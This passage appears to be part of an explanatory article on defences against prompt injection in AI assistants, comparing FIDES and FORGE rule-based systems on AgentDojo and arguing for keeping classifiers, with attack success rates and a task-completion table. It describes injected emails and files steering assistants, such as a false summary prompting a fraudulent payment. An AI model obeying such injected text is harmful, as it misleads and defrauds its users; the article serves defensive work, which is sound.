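Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks and a fixed set of attacks. In these tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With FIDES's rules switched off, 21 succeeded because the main model sometimes opened untrusted text, and none succeeded with the rules on. Blocking fixed attacks would be weak evidence that a classifier is secure, but FIDES relies on rules for its protection, so a cleverly worded email should not defeat it unless the labels are wrong or the software has a bug.

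The price was that the assistant completed fewer tasks, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | Ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling stored text. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. A better model can't complete the tasks that the rules are meant to block. Many of the banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. The tested version also left out the yes-or-no answers, which might have let it complete a few more tasks.

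More precise rules can reduce the loss. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes FORGE, a system that records which messages and files may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email only if it is going to an outsider, depends on untrusted text and contains sensitive information, so an assistant could still send an outsider a summary of a public document. On AgentDojo, FORGE stopped attacks about as well as designs like FIDES and completed substantially more tasks. Somebody has to write the rules, however, and FORGE's guarantee depends on those rules matching what the user wants.

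### Why keep a classifier

Permission rules do not cover everything an injection can do. For example, a false summary may persuade the user to pay a fraudulent invoice. Rules about the assistant's own actions will not stop that payment, but a classifier might catch the email that caused it.

Classifiers also reduce the number of attacks that reach the rules. When an adaptive attacker targeted Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding task, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 2.09% with them, according to VentureBeat. The safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, though the remaining success rate is too high for an assistant with unlimited powers. In the LLMail-Inject contest, teams that beat the judge needed about 500 attempts on average to do so. A provider that saw those attempts could block the sender or study the attack before it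 succeeded.

Another safeguard is to ask the user to approve every risky action, but Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of the requests, as hospital staff tire of alarms. A filter that removes most injections beforehand leaves fewer suspicious requests for the user to judge. Microsoft combines several of these layers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists spotlighting and Prompt Shields among Microsoft's defences, alongside its work on FIDES. Once the rules ensure that a missed injection does little harm, the classifier no longer needs a threshold as low as one in a million, and it can let most ordinary mail through.
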